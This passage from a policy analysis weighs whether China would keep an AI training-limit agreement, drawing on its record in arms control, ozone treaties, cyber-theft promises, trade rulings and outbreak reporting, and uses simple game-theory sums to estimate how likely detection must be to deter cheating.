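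- **The treaty on intermediate-range missiles.** The Senate had approved this 1987 treaty with Moscow. Trump withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating and complaining that the treaty did not cover China.

The AI talks that began in Geneva also lapsed when the administration changed. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might move slowly and that California could go first. California can set rules for companies that operate there, but it can't promise China that Washington will limit AI training.

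In the earlier stag hunt example, if China considers defeat as bad as a catastrophe, it needs to be about 69 percent sure that the United States will hold back. Suppose an agreement has to survive two changes of president, and each new president has a 25 percent chance of abandoning it. The chance that it survives both is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. That falls short of 69 percent even if the United States never cheats. The 25 percent is invented, but even a modest risk at each election adds up.

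This calculation makes the United States look somewhat less reliable than it is, because it counts withdrawal as secret cheating. In all three cases the United States left openly, so the other parties knew they had to respond. China would be in much less danger if an American president gave a year's notice and then resumed training than if American companies trained in secret. A long notice period, with inspections continuing until it ended, would therefore lower the level of trust China needed.

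The same reasoning explains why China can agree to an incident channel with a government it doesn't trust. China would lose very little if the next president closed the channel, but it could take years to recover if it had stopped building frontier models for three years and the United States then walked away. A cautious Chinese adviser could recommend refusing a training limit for that reason alone, even if the adviser feared superintelligence and believed that Trump would keep his word.

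## Check China's record in arms control

Americans would have to rely on China for just as long, and they can judge it by an older record. Since the early 1980s, Beijing has made promises about nuclear, chemical and missile technology. It has kept some well and others badly, and has refused to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal. None of the promises concerned AI, but some required China to give up military power or admit foreign inspectors, as a limit on AI training would.

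### How to choose the cases

Selective examples can easily make China's record look good or bad. In its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office wrote that China had signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties and "strictly complies with their obligations". Its list naturally leaves out the treaties China declined to join, such as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. A sceptic could be equally selective by listing only China's missile sales to Pakistan.

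To avoid this, this section selects cases by subject, before looking at how they turned out. It considers the main limits on weapons of mass destruction, and on the missiles that carry them, that other governments have pressed China to accept since about 1980. These include the five cases below and the Biological Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1984. The convention has no inspections, so it provides little evidence about compliance.

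Joining a treaty and complying with it are separate questions, because a government can join and then cheat, or obey a treaty it never ratified. And if China joined a treaty because it wanted the result anyway, that doesn't show it would accept a limit it didn't want.

Even careful scholars find it hard to choose cases neutrally. Evan Medeiros, an American specialist on China, studied nuclear and missile exports in his doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), which covers the same subject as his later book *Reluctant Restraint*. He chose these exports partly because that was where Chinese policy had changed most and Washington had pressed hardest. He explained this openly, but the choice probably makes American pressure look more effective than it usually is.

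### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, only the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may have them. These five must not help other countries get them, and must negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. China, which first tested in 1964, is one of the five, but for two decades it denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly. In the early 1980s, according to Medeiros, Chinese organisations exported nuclear equipment without international safeguards and directly helped Pakistan's weapons programme.

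China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the NPT in March 1992. The NPT did not require China to give up any warheads. Medeiros found that American policy had no influence on China's decision to join the treaty. He attributed it to the treaty's wide acceptance and to Beijing's new view that the treaty was valuable for China's security. France had also announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

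China took longer to comply. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges at a site without safeguards. In May 1996, after the United States threatened sanctions, China promised to stop helping such sites. The next year it promised not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran, even though the NPT allowed such cooperation. Medeiros thinks that China would probably not have made the Iran promise without American pressure, but that pressure over Pakistan only sped up a change already under way.

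China's behaviour improved a great deal after it joined the NPT, but this took years and outside pressure. By the early 2000s its nuclear exports were few and under safeguards. Pakistan remained an exception. China later built more reactors there despite objections that this broke the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control group it had joined in 2004.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

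The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions of any size. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature and eight weeks after China's last announced test. The United States signed the same day. Neither has ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty can't take effect unless both ratify it, though signatories are still expected not to undermine it.

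Signing the nuclear test ban put China at a disadvantage. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, points out in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. The ban therefore held back China's work on new warheads and on the reliability of old ones. Chinese leaders also remembered that in 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had tried to bring China into an earlier test ban to keep it from getting the bomb. Chinese leaders had concluded that the superpowers restrict testing once they have done enough of their own.

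So China's signature is the best evidence that Beijing will sometimes accept a limit that keeps it behind. But China finished a series of tests before signing, and nearly thirty years later its government still says it is preparing to carry out the treaty.

Whether China has complied is disputed. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused it of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. American officials put the explosion at 10 tons, tiny for a nuclear weapon. China called the charge groundless. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the treaty's monitoring network detected two small seismic events near China's test site that day. The organisation that runs the network could not determine the cause, because the events were far below the 500 tons it can reliably identify. A Norwegian monitoring centre could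 not rule out an earthquake. Satellite images show new tunnels and buildings at the site, but these do not prove that China has tested or plans to. The accusation could be true, but no published evidence settles it.

The two governments have discussed the charge quietly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), CNN reported in October that they had discussed visiting each other's test sites and that China had proposed visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that offer, which would have been remarkable from such a secretive government.

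### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals and open them to international inspectors. China signed in January 1993 and ratified in April 1997, just before the treaty took effect.

By the end of 2024, China had received 701 chemical weapons inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to its State Council Information Office. The office says no other country has declared more industrial facilities or received more inspections. Those totals partly reflect the size of China's chemical industry. Still, Beijing has allowed foreign inspectors into Chinese commercial plants about 18 times a year.

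The inspections can't rule out a secret programme, because inspectors visit the sites China declares. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection elsewhere in another member's territory, but none ever has. In recent years the US State Department has declined to certify that China is fully complying, citing research on drugs and toxins that might have military uses.

Exports caused more trouble in the 1990s, when Chinese companies sold chemicals to Iranian organisations that the US government linked to weapons production. But in 1993 the US government also wrongly insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. An American accusation alone therefore does not prove a Chinese breach.

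China had strong reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its government estimates that Japanese chemical weapons caused more than 200,000 casualties in China during the Second World War, and the treaty obliges Japan to pay for destroying the shells it left behind. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. Because China had nuclear weapons, it gave up relatively little by renouncing chemical ones. Medeiros again found no American influence on the decision to join. A limit on AI training would be a harder test, because China expects much more from AI than it did from chemical weapons.

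### Promises about missile exports

In 1987 seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China had no part in writing the rules and has never been a member. Instead it made a series of promises to Washington:

- **1992:** China promised in writing to follow the regime's guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions it had imposed over missile technology for Pakistan.
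- **1993:** Washington imposed sanctions again after concluding that China had sent Pakistan equipment for the M-11 missile.
- **1994:** China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching the regime's limits.
- **2000:** China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It published export controls in 2002.
- **2001:** The United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for helping Pakistan's missile programme. It did the same to other Chinese suppliers in 2023 and 2024.

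The dispute over the M-11 was about how to measure its range. China argued that the missile's advertised range was below 300 kilometres. But it could carry more than 500 kilograms, so it would fly further with a lighter warhead. The words "inherently capable" were meant to cover missiles that could exceed 300 kilometres in this way.

Medeiros found that China repeatedly interpreted its promises narrowly, while American officials often exaggerated what it had promised. The same could happen with the promise on military AI that Bessent announced.

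China had several reasons to keep exporting missiles. Its aerospace companies wanted the money, and its leaders wanted to strengthen Pakistan against India. They also used missile sales to press Washington to limit arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese strategists did not regard missiles as comparable to nuclear or chemical weapons, so they saw little value in the export rule itself. American pressure produced some restraint, but it held up poorly.

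### Refusing limits on nuclear forces

China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons. Its government says it keeps them at the minimum level needed for national security and will never join an arms race. But it has never said how many weapons that minimum is or what would count as an arms race. Kristensen and colleagues note that these policies evidently do not forbid China's current build-up.

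China had about 260 warheads in 2015, according to the estimates Wu cites. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* put the total at about 600, and Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 620 in 2026. China has also been building about 350 new missile silos. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it reported slower production through 2024 and no longer repeats its earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035.

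All these numbers are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's estimate only by assuming that China has made up to 160 warheads for the new silos. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has historically underestimated the build-up. That is a fair complaint about recent years, but an earlier American projection was far too high. In 1984 American intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon counted only slightly more than 200.

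Beijing's main argument for refusing limits is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States had 5,042 warheads and Russia 5,420 in January 2026, as the news site Vesti.az reported. The United States would have to scrap nearly nine-tenths of its warheads to match China's total. China says that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts first, and that others should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

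China held talks on nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023, but suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* explains that Beijing does not think nuclear issues should be kept apart from the wider relationship. AI talks could also break down over disputes elsewhere in the relationship.

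The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House said that Trump had called for three-way arms control talks with China and Russia (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). In October Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that it would be unfair to expect China to take on the same obligations as the other two.

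A month later Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits, but according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first.

That morning Trump had told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads. A real offer would be important, because the United States would still have about five times as many warheads as China. But Trump was paraphrasing, and Beijing has not published any such offer.

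Analysts disagree about what the build-up is for. Wu emphasises China's fear that American missiles and missile defences could leave it unable to retaliate after an attack. If that fear is the reason, China might stop once it felt secure, and American restraint would help. According to Semafor, Tong Zhao, another specialist, thinks Chinese leaders believed that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness, and that they wanted to undermine American confidence. A build-up with that aim has no obvious stopping point. The white paper gives little explanation of the build-up, so it doesn't settle the question.

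### Learning, adaptation and American pressure

In a 1996 article, Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, examined whether China's arms control policy had changed through "learning" or "adaptation". A government that learns comes to believe that limits can make it safer, while one that adapts still sees security as a contest but finds cooperation useful for the moment. Johnston thought that most of the change in Chinese policy up to then was adaptation.

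A government that has adapted without learning may stop complying when the pressure eases. China's behaviour looks more like learning on nuclear exports, where most of its restraint lasted, and like adaptation on missiles.

Johnston later found a third possibility in *Social States*, which examines China's part in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and asks why a government might cooperate against its material interests. He described three ways this can happen. Diplomats may copy what others do (mimicking), a government may seek approval or avoid embarrassment (social influence), or its officials may come to believe in the rules (persuasion). He argued that China signed the CTBT largely because of social influence, since it wanted to look like a responsible power and did not want to be blamed for wrecking a treaty that most countries supported.

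Medeiros gives more weight to American policy, arguing that rewards, such as nuclear technology and satellite launches, and punishments, such as sanctions, explain much of the change in China's exports. But these incentives worked best when China already accepted the rule, had officials able to enforce it and wanted good relations with the United States. All of these conditions came to favour restraint on nuclear exports, but few favoured restraint on missile exports.

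He relied partly on interviews, and officials tend to remember their own negotiations as important. The records that would show exactly what Washington offered were classified. But his account fits the timing of the missile promises, several of which came when Washington lifted or waived sanctions.

Medeiros also found that American pressure had a drawback, because Chinese officials came to treat promises made to Washington as political favours that depended on good relations. They reversed some of those promises in response to American missile defence plans. China could treat an AI agreement between only the two countries the same way. If many countries belonged and an international body did the inspecting, China would find it harder to dismiss the rules as an American demand, and would face more embarrassment if it broke them.

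Johnston and Medeiros are each partly right, but about different decisions. China joined the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention without much American help, while the United States had more influence over what Chinese companies sold abroad. Exchanges with American experts also helped China develop its own arms control specialists, who later worked on its export rules. The unofficial AI dialogues could have a similar effect, although in arms control that took about two decades.

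### Does China accept equal limits and reject unequal ones?

A common reading of this record is that China resists limits that would lock it into an inferior position and accepts limits that apply equally to everyone. The table shows how well this reading fits the five cases.

| Case | Are the rules the same for all? | Would they keep China behind? | What China did | Does the pattern fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
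| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No. They favour China and four others | No | Joined, then gradually tightened its exports | Partly. China accepted inequality that favoured it |
| Test ban | Yes | Yes, in warhead design | Signed but did not ratify | No, or only because it has not ratified |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | No | Joined and accepted inspections | Yes |
| Missile export promises | Yes on paper, but China had no part in writing them | Not in its own forces | Promised, then stretched or broke its word | Partly. Money and Pakistan mattered more than rank |
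| Limits on nuclear forces | It depends on the ceiling | Yes, at today's levels | Refused | Yes |

The pattern clearly fits only two of the five cases. It holds for the size of nuclear arsenals, where China has the most to lose, but the NPT shows that Beijing does not object to unequal rules as such.

The pattern also doesn't explain why China avoids measures that would treat everyone alike and wouldn't limit its forces. Wu notes that Beijing has been reluctant even to discuss openness about weapons and advance notice of missile launches, though it has a launch notification agreement with Russia and gave Washington notice of a long-range missile test in September 2024. Wu explains that China has put developing its weapons ahead of reassuring its rivals, and has relied on secrecy while its forces were weaker. He thinks it should give more weight to reassurance as it grows stronger.

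A better rule is that China protects its chance to catch up, and hides its forces while it feels vulnerable. Even this rule doesn't explain why China signed the CTBT when it was far behind. But it does suggest that China would find the restrictions on chip research in MIRI's draft AI agreement harder to accept than a common training ceiling. A ceiling far below what American companies already use would resemble the deep American cuts that China demands in nuclear talks.

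Declaring chip locations might be harder still for China. It has let inspectors into chemical plants, but losing those plants would not leave it unable to defend itself. MIRI's draft permits attacks on data centres, so Chinese generals could see the declaration as a list of targets.

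## Check China's record on ozone, cyber theft and trade

China's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether it has kept some of its weapons promises. Its record on ozone-destroying chemicals, commercial hacking and trade is easier to judge, because foreign scientists, security companies and trade panels could measure what China did after making its promises. These cases may make China look slightly more reliable than it is, since governments probably behave better when others can check.

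### How air samples exposed a banned gas

In 1991, China joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One of these chemicals was CFC-11, which factories used to expand insulating foam. The treaty's members agreed to stop producing it by 2010, and reported that output had been close to zero since 2006.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that someone was still making it. The amount in the air had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. Because CFC-11 breaks down at a roughly known rate, they could calculate how much new gas was entering the air. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13 percent. (Each ± marks one standard deviation, so the true figure has roughly a two-in-three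 chance of lying within the range.)

Changes in high-altitude winds might account for up to half of that rise, but they couldn't explain why the difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown. For old foam to explain the rise, it would have had to start leaking twice as fast, which seemed improbable. After 2012, air samples from a Hawaiian observatory that had high levels of CFC-11 also had high levels of industrial chemicals from eastern Asia, which was a further clue to the source.

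Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues then combined measurements from stations much closer to the source, in South Korea and Japan, with four computer models of how air moves. In May 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 more tonnes a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the source more precisely than by province, and nobody had identified where the rest of the increase came from.

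### Who cheated, and what Beijing did about it

Undercover investigators had already found some of the companies using CFC-11. In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* reported that 18 companies in 10 provinces had confirmed using the gas. Company executives said this was common practice in their industry.

They did so because CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and easy to make in a hidden workshop. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) cites an article by Shandong's head of compliance, who also blamed the low risk of punishment. Staff at a Hebei factory told the investigators that they hid their materials after being tipped off about visits by central inspectors. One Shandong company had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 in less than a year.

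Beijing disputed the scale of the problem. An environment ministry spokesman said earlier investigations had found no large-scale illegal use. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, doubted that the market could absorb so much gas. By one estimate, foam makers release only a tenth of the CFC-11 they use, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions would imply 70,000 tonnes of use, more than China's entire production quota for the main legal substitute. The objection was reasonable, but it depends heavily on the one-tenth figure. By later industry estimates, between 20 and 55 percent of the gas escapes while companies make it and blow the foam, so the same emissions would require only about 13,000 to 34,000 tonnes.

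The ministry cracked down anyway, and China described the campaign to the treaty's other members in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials demolished two secret factories in July 2018, one behind a seafood workshop, and a third in May 2019. They inspected 1,172 companies in late 2018 but fined only six, for a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000).

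Controlling the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, was probably more effective than searching for workshops. Only 16 chemical plants in China produced it as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry stationed inspectors at all of them and ordered the plants to install continuous monitoring. Ten large chemical companies also set up a fund that paid informants up to 500,000 yuan.

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, or 26 ± 9 percent, in a single year, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). Measurements from the Korean and Japanese stations showed that eastern China's emissions had fallen by 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 level, to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, which was no higher than before the cheating began. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 percent of the global fall.

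Foreign detection probably explains only part of the drop in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of chemicals associated with making CFC-11 began to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018, perhaps before the first paper appeared. Chinese inspectors also found only a small fraction of the production that the air samples implied, so most of the culprits may have escaped punishment. The new foam will leak CFC-11 for years. Still, the cheating largely stopped, and the improvement seems to extend to other gases. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found evidence that China had phased out a related chemical.

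Small companies profited from the cheating, local officials failed to stop it, and the central government suppressed it once it became an international embarrassment. Nothing in this evidence suggests that Beijing ordered it. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a province protected an undeclared data centre for the sake of local investment.

### A gas that Beijing has been slower to control

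China's record on another gas under the same treaty gives less reason for confidence. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate thousands of times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment, which China accepted in 2021, requires governments to destroy as much HFC-23 as practicable.

Global HFC-23 emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 tonnes in 2023 but were still five times what countries had reported for 2021, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024). Eastern China's emissions were also well above reported levels. They made up 40 percent of the total, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, which noted that China might be violating the agreement. The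 treaty's scientific panel (SAP) could not explain between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes of the 2023 emissions, even after counting every known source.

In September 2026 a Chinese vice minister said the country had exceeded its Kigali targets, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). That could be true of the gases companies make to sell, even if plants release more HFC-23 than their operators report. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November, they agreed only to encourage governments to share measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Its summary doesn't name any country as responsible for the gap.

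The difference may be who would have to pay. The companies that funded the rewards for informants make HCFC-22, and the secret CFC-11 workshops were breaking rules that legal chemical makers had to follow. But HFC-23 comes from the HCFC-22 makers' own plants, so they would be informing on themselves and would have to pay to destroy a gas they cannot sell. A frontier AI company that broke a training limit would be more like these large, legal manufacturers than like a secret workshop.

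### The promise not to steal business secrets

At the White House in September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with "the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement did not ban ordinary spying. It would not have forbidden the recent theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office by hackers whom American officials linked to China.

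China made the promise under pressure. In 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of break-ins at American businesses to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai, and in 2014 the United States indicted five of the unit's officers. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions on hackers and on companies that used what they stole. In August, shortly before Xi's state visit, American newspapers reported that officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington, and the two sides settled the wording in several days of talks.

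At first the promise seemed to work. In June 2016 the security company FireEye published a study of 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China. The number of networks they were breaking into had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the publicity about Chinese hacking and the American threats. Xi's campaign against corruption may also have discouraged officers from stealing secrets for private customers. Less hopefully, the work may have moved from the army to the better-hidden hackers of the Ministry of State Security. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the fall may reflect greater skill rather than restraint. Most likely, Beijing was already bringing its hackers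 under tighter control, and the promise gave it a further reason to cut back on the most conspicuous commercial theft.

The improvement didn't last. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within a day of the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the promise allowed. The next month the United States indicted two Chinese men for a long hacking campaign that broke into companies through their computer service providers, and several allies joined in blaming China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges. By then the United States had imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods over trade and technology, so China had less to gain by keeping the promise.

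Kimmel calls the promise "short-lived and unenforceable" and points out that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". To prove a breach, American officials would have to show who broke in, that the Chinese government supported it, and that it did so to help a business. Suppose hackers stole a jet engine design that both China's air force and its state-owned airliner company could use. If an officer took it for the air force and a colleague later passed it to the company, the two governments could argue indefinitely about whether that broke the promise.

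Chinese officials had the same difficulty with the United States. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that American intelligence had spied on the Chinese company Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. The US government said it did not give foreign business secrets to American companies, but China could not check that.

An AI agreement that forbade training a model "in order to gain a military advantage" would have the same flaw. MIRI's draft agreement largely avoids it because its limits apply whatever the model is for. Its exceptions for uses such as medicine, however, would still lead to some disputes about purpose.

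### How China responds to trade rulings

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. If a member thinks another has broken the rules, it can take the case to a panel of trade experts. If the accused member loses, it gets a "reasonable period", usually up to 15 months, to change the offending measure. If it does not, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs.

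In 2018 James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours free trade, reviewed the 22 disputes against China that had ended by then. China had taken some step to open its market in all but one, which the complaining country did not pursue. Many of the disputes were settled before a ruling, as in 2004, when China agreed to end a tax rebate that favoured Chinese-made chips. China made other changes after losing cases. In 2015, for example, it abolished its export quotas and duties on rare earths after losing a case over them.

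"Some step" is a low standard, however, and several of the changes were largely formal:

- **Card payments.** A panel ruled in 2012 that China had discriminated against foreign payment companies. China removed some of the rules but took years to create a working licence system. American Express received a licence to process domestic payments in 2020, and Mastercard's joint venture received one in 2023.
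- **Electrical steel.** After losing in 2012, China recalculated its duties on American steel and kept them. The United States won again in 2015, but China had let the duties expire a few months earlier.
- **Car parts.** China imposed extra charges on imported parts in 2005 and removed them in 2009, after it had lost the case. Meanwhile foreign carmakers had a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers.

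The legal scholar Timothy Webster called his 2014 study of China's record *Paper Compliance*. There is no agreed count of how many changes were only on paper, because the answer depends on whether one examines the law or the market. The US Trade Representative's office, which takes the harsher view, has complained for years that China changes the particular practice it loses a case over but keeps the policy behind it. Officials also often pressure foreign companies to share their technology without putting anything in writing, which makes the pressure hard to challenge. In 2025, China restricted rare earth exports again, this time citing national security.

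The car parts case also shows that a government can profit from a breach until it has to stop, because the WTO does not normally make the loser pay for past harm. This would be a much worse problem with AI, since a country that broke an agreement by training a model would still have the model after admitting the breach.

The American record is no better. The United States has faced roughly three times as many WTO complaints as China. It has complied with many rulings but openly defied others. It lost a case over cotton subsidies in 2005 and later paid Brazil about $147 million a year not to retaliate, while the subsidies continued. It never fully changed the gambling laws that Antigua successfully challenged. In 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against up to $3.6 billion of American trade a year because the United States had not corrected the way it calculated certain duties.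 By then, no country had received such permission against China.

The United States also blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body until it stopped functioning in December 2019. A member that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing to a body with no judges, as the United States did in 2020 after a panel ruled against its tariffs on China. China joined the European Union and others in a substitute system for appeals, although China also has an interest in being able to challenge American tariffs.

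China's worst failure on trade came outside the WTO. In January 2020 it promised the Trump administration that over two years it would buy $200 billion more in American goods and services than at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, found from monthly trade data that China bought about 57 percent of the total it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, particularly in travel, and the target was unrealistic from the start. The United States also kept most of its tariffs in place regardless of how much China bought, so Beijing had little to gain by trying harder.

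### When sovereignty or embarrassment prevailed

In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for the historic rights it claimed across most of the South China Sea. The Philippines had brought the case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China has ratified. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was about sovereignty, which the convention doesn't cover, and declared the ruling void. It kept the artificial islands it had built, although Xi had said beside Obama in September 2015, on the day of the hacking promise, that China did not intend to militarise them. A few months after the ruling, China let Filipino fishermen return to one disputed reef, but as a favour to a friendlier Philippine president, and it later drove them off again. Great powers often reject court rulings on their security. The United States did so in 1986, when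 the International Court of Justice ruled that it had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua.

The early weeks of COVID-19 are a closer parallel to an AI accident. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak could be an international emergency. After hiding the SARS epidemic in 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual diseases directly to Beijing. In December 2019 local officials in Wuhan kept the first cases out of the system, and police soon reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. National officials withheld information too. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by early January, but it became public only on 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released it without permission. The authorities closed Zhang's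 laboratory the next day for "rectification". They did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. A year later, China refused to give foreign investigators the raw data on its earliest known patients.

### The conditions for better compliance

The table compares the cases on the points that seem to explain the different results.

| Case | Could outsiders detect a breach? | What stood in the way of compliance? | What could other countries do? | Result |
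|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Yes, though it took years | Profits of small illegal companies | Embarrass China before the treaty's members | Largely corrected |
| HFC-23 | Yes, but not plant by plant | Costs to large legal companies | Embarrass China, but few have named it | Large gap remains |
| Commercial hacking | Partly. They could rarely prove the purpose | Useful secrets for companies and the state | Impose sanctions | Improved, then relapsed |
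| WTO rulings | Yes, if the rule was in writing | Profits of protected industries | Retaliate with tariffs | Usually changed, sometimes only on paper |
| Purchases of US goods | Yes, every month | An unrealistic target | Raise tariffs that were already high | Failed |
| South China Sea | Yes, by satellite | Territorial claims and military bases | Protest and send ships | Refused |
| COVID-19 | Not in time | Reputation of local and national officials | Very little in the first weeks | Information withheld |

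China complied best when outsiders could see what it was doing and point to a definite act that broke the rules, and when stopping did not threaten the state's security or its leaders' standing. Detection alone was not enough, since anyone could see the islands and the missing purchases. It also helped if China had something to lose by continuing, such as its reputation within a treaty it valued or access to a market. Sanctions worked better when Washington threatened them than after it imposed them. With so few cases, no one can tell how much each condition contributed, but together they explain the results better than a general tendency to keep or break promises.

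A training limit would meet only some of these conditions. Its main rule could be a number, so the two sides would argue less about intent. But a breach might come from a national project that China's leaders considered vital, and they would not shut that down as readily as a few foam factories. Detection would also have to be much faster than it was for CFC-11, whose emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone published the evidence. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

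An incident channel could fail the way disease reporting did. The first people to know about an escaped AI system would be engineers and local officials, who might expect punishment for reporting it. China could agree to the channel in good faith and still stay silent during the first days, when a warning would be most useful. Washington could ask Beijing to protect employees who report accidents, and should give American employees the same protection. Both governments could also agree not to impose sanctions in response to a prompt report, so officials have less reason to wait.

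## Ask whether compliance could be checked and delivered

China's government could deliberately break an AI agreement by training a forbidden model in secret, which foreign monitors would have to catch. A Chinese company or province could also break the agreement by ignoring Beijing's orders, as the makers of CFC-11 did, and only Beijing could enforce those orders.

### How likely detection has to be

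In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 14, a two-sided race −10 and mutual restraint 0. Suppose China secretly breaks a training limit. If nobody notices, it gets 14. If the United States finds out, it abandons the agreement and both countries race, so China gets −10. If d is the probability of detection, China's expected payoff from cheating is:

14(1 − d) − 10d = 14 − 24d

Complying is worth 0, so cheating is the worse choice when d is above 14/24, or about 58 percent. Monitors could therefore deter cheating without being certain to catch it. If a secret project took three years, they would need just over a 25 percent chance of finding it each year, although a discovery in the third year might come too late.

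Rewarding compliance lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. With the benefits worth 15 from the earlier example, honest compliance is worth 15, undetected cheating 29 and detected cheating −10, so a 36 percent chance of detection is enough. Without those benefits, the threshold is 58 percent, and it would rise to 62.5 percent if monitors had a 10 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest country and restarting the race.

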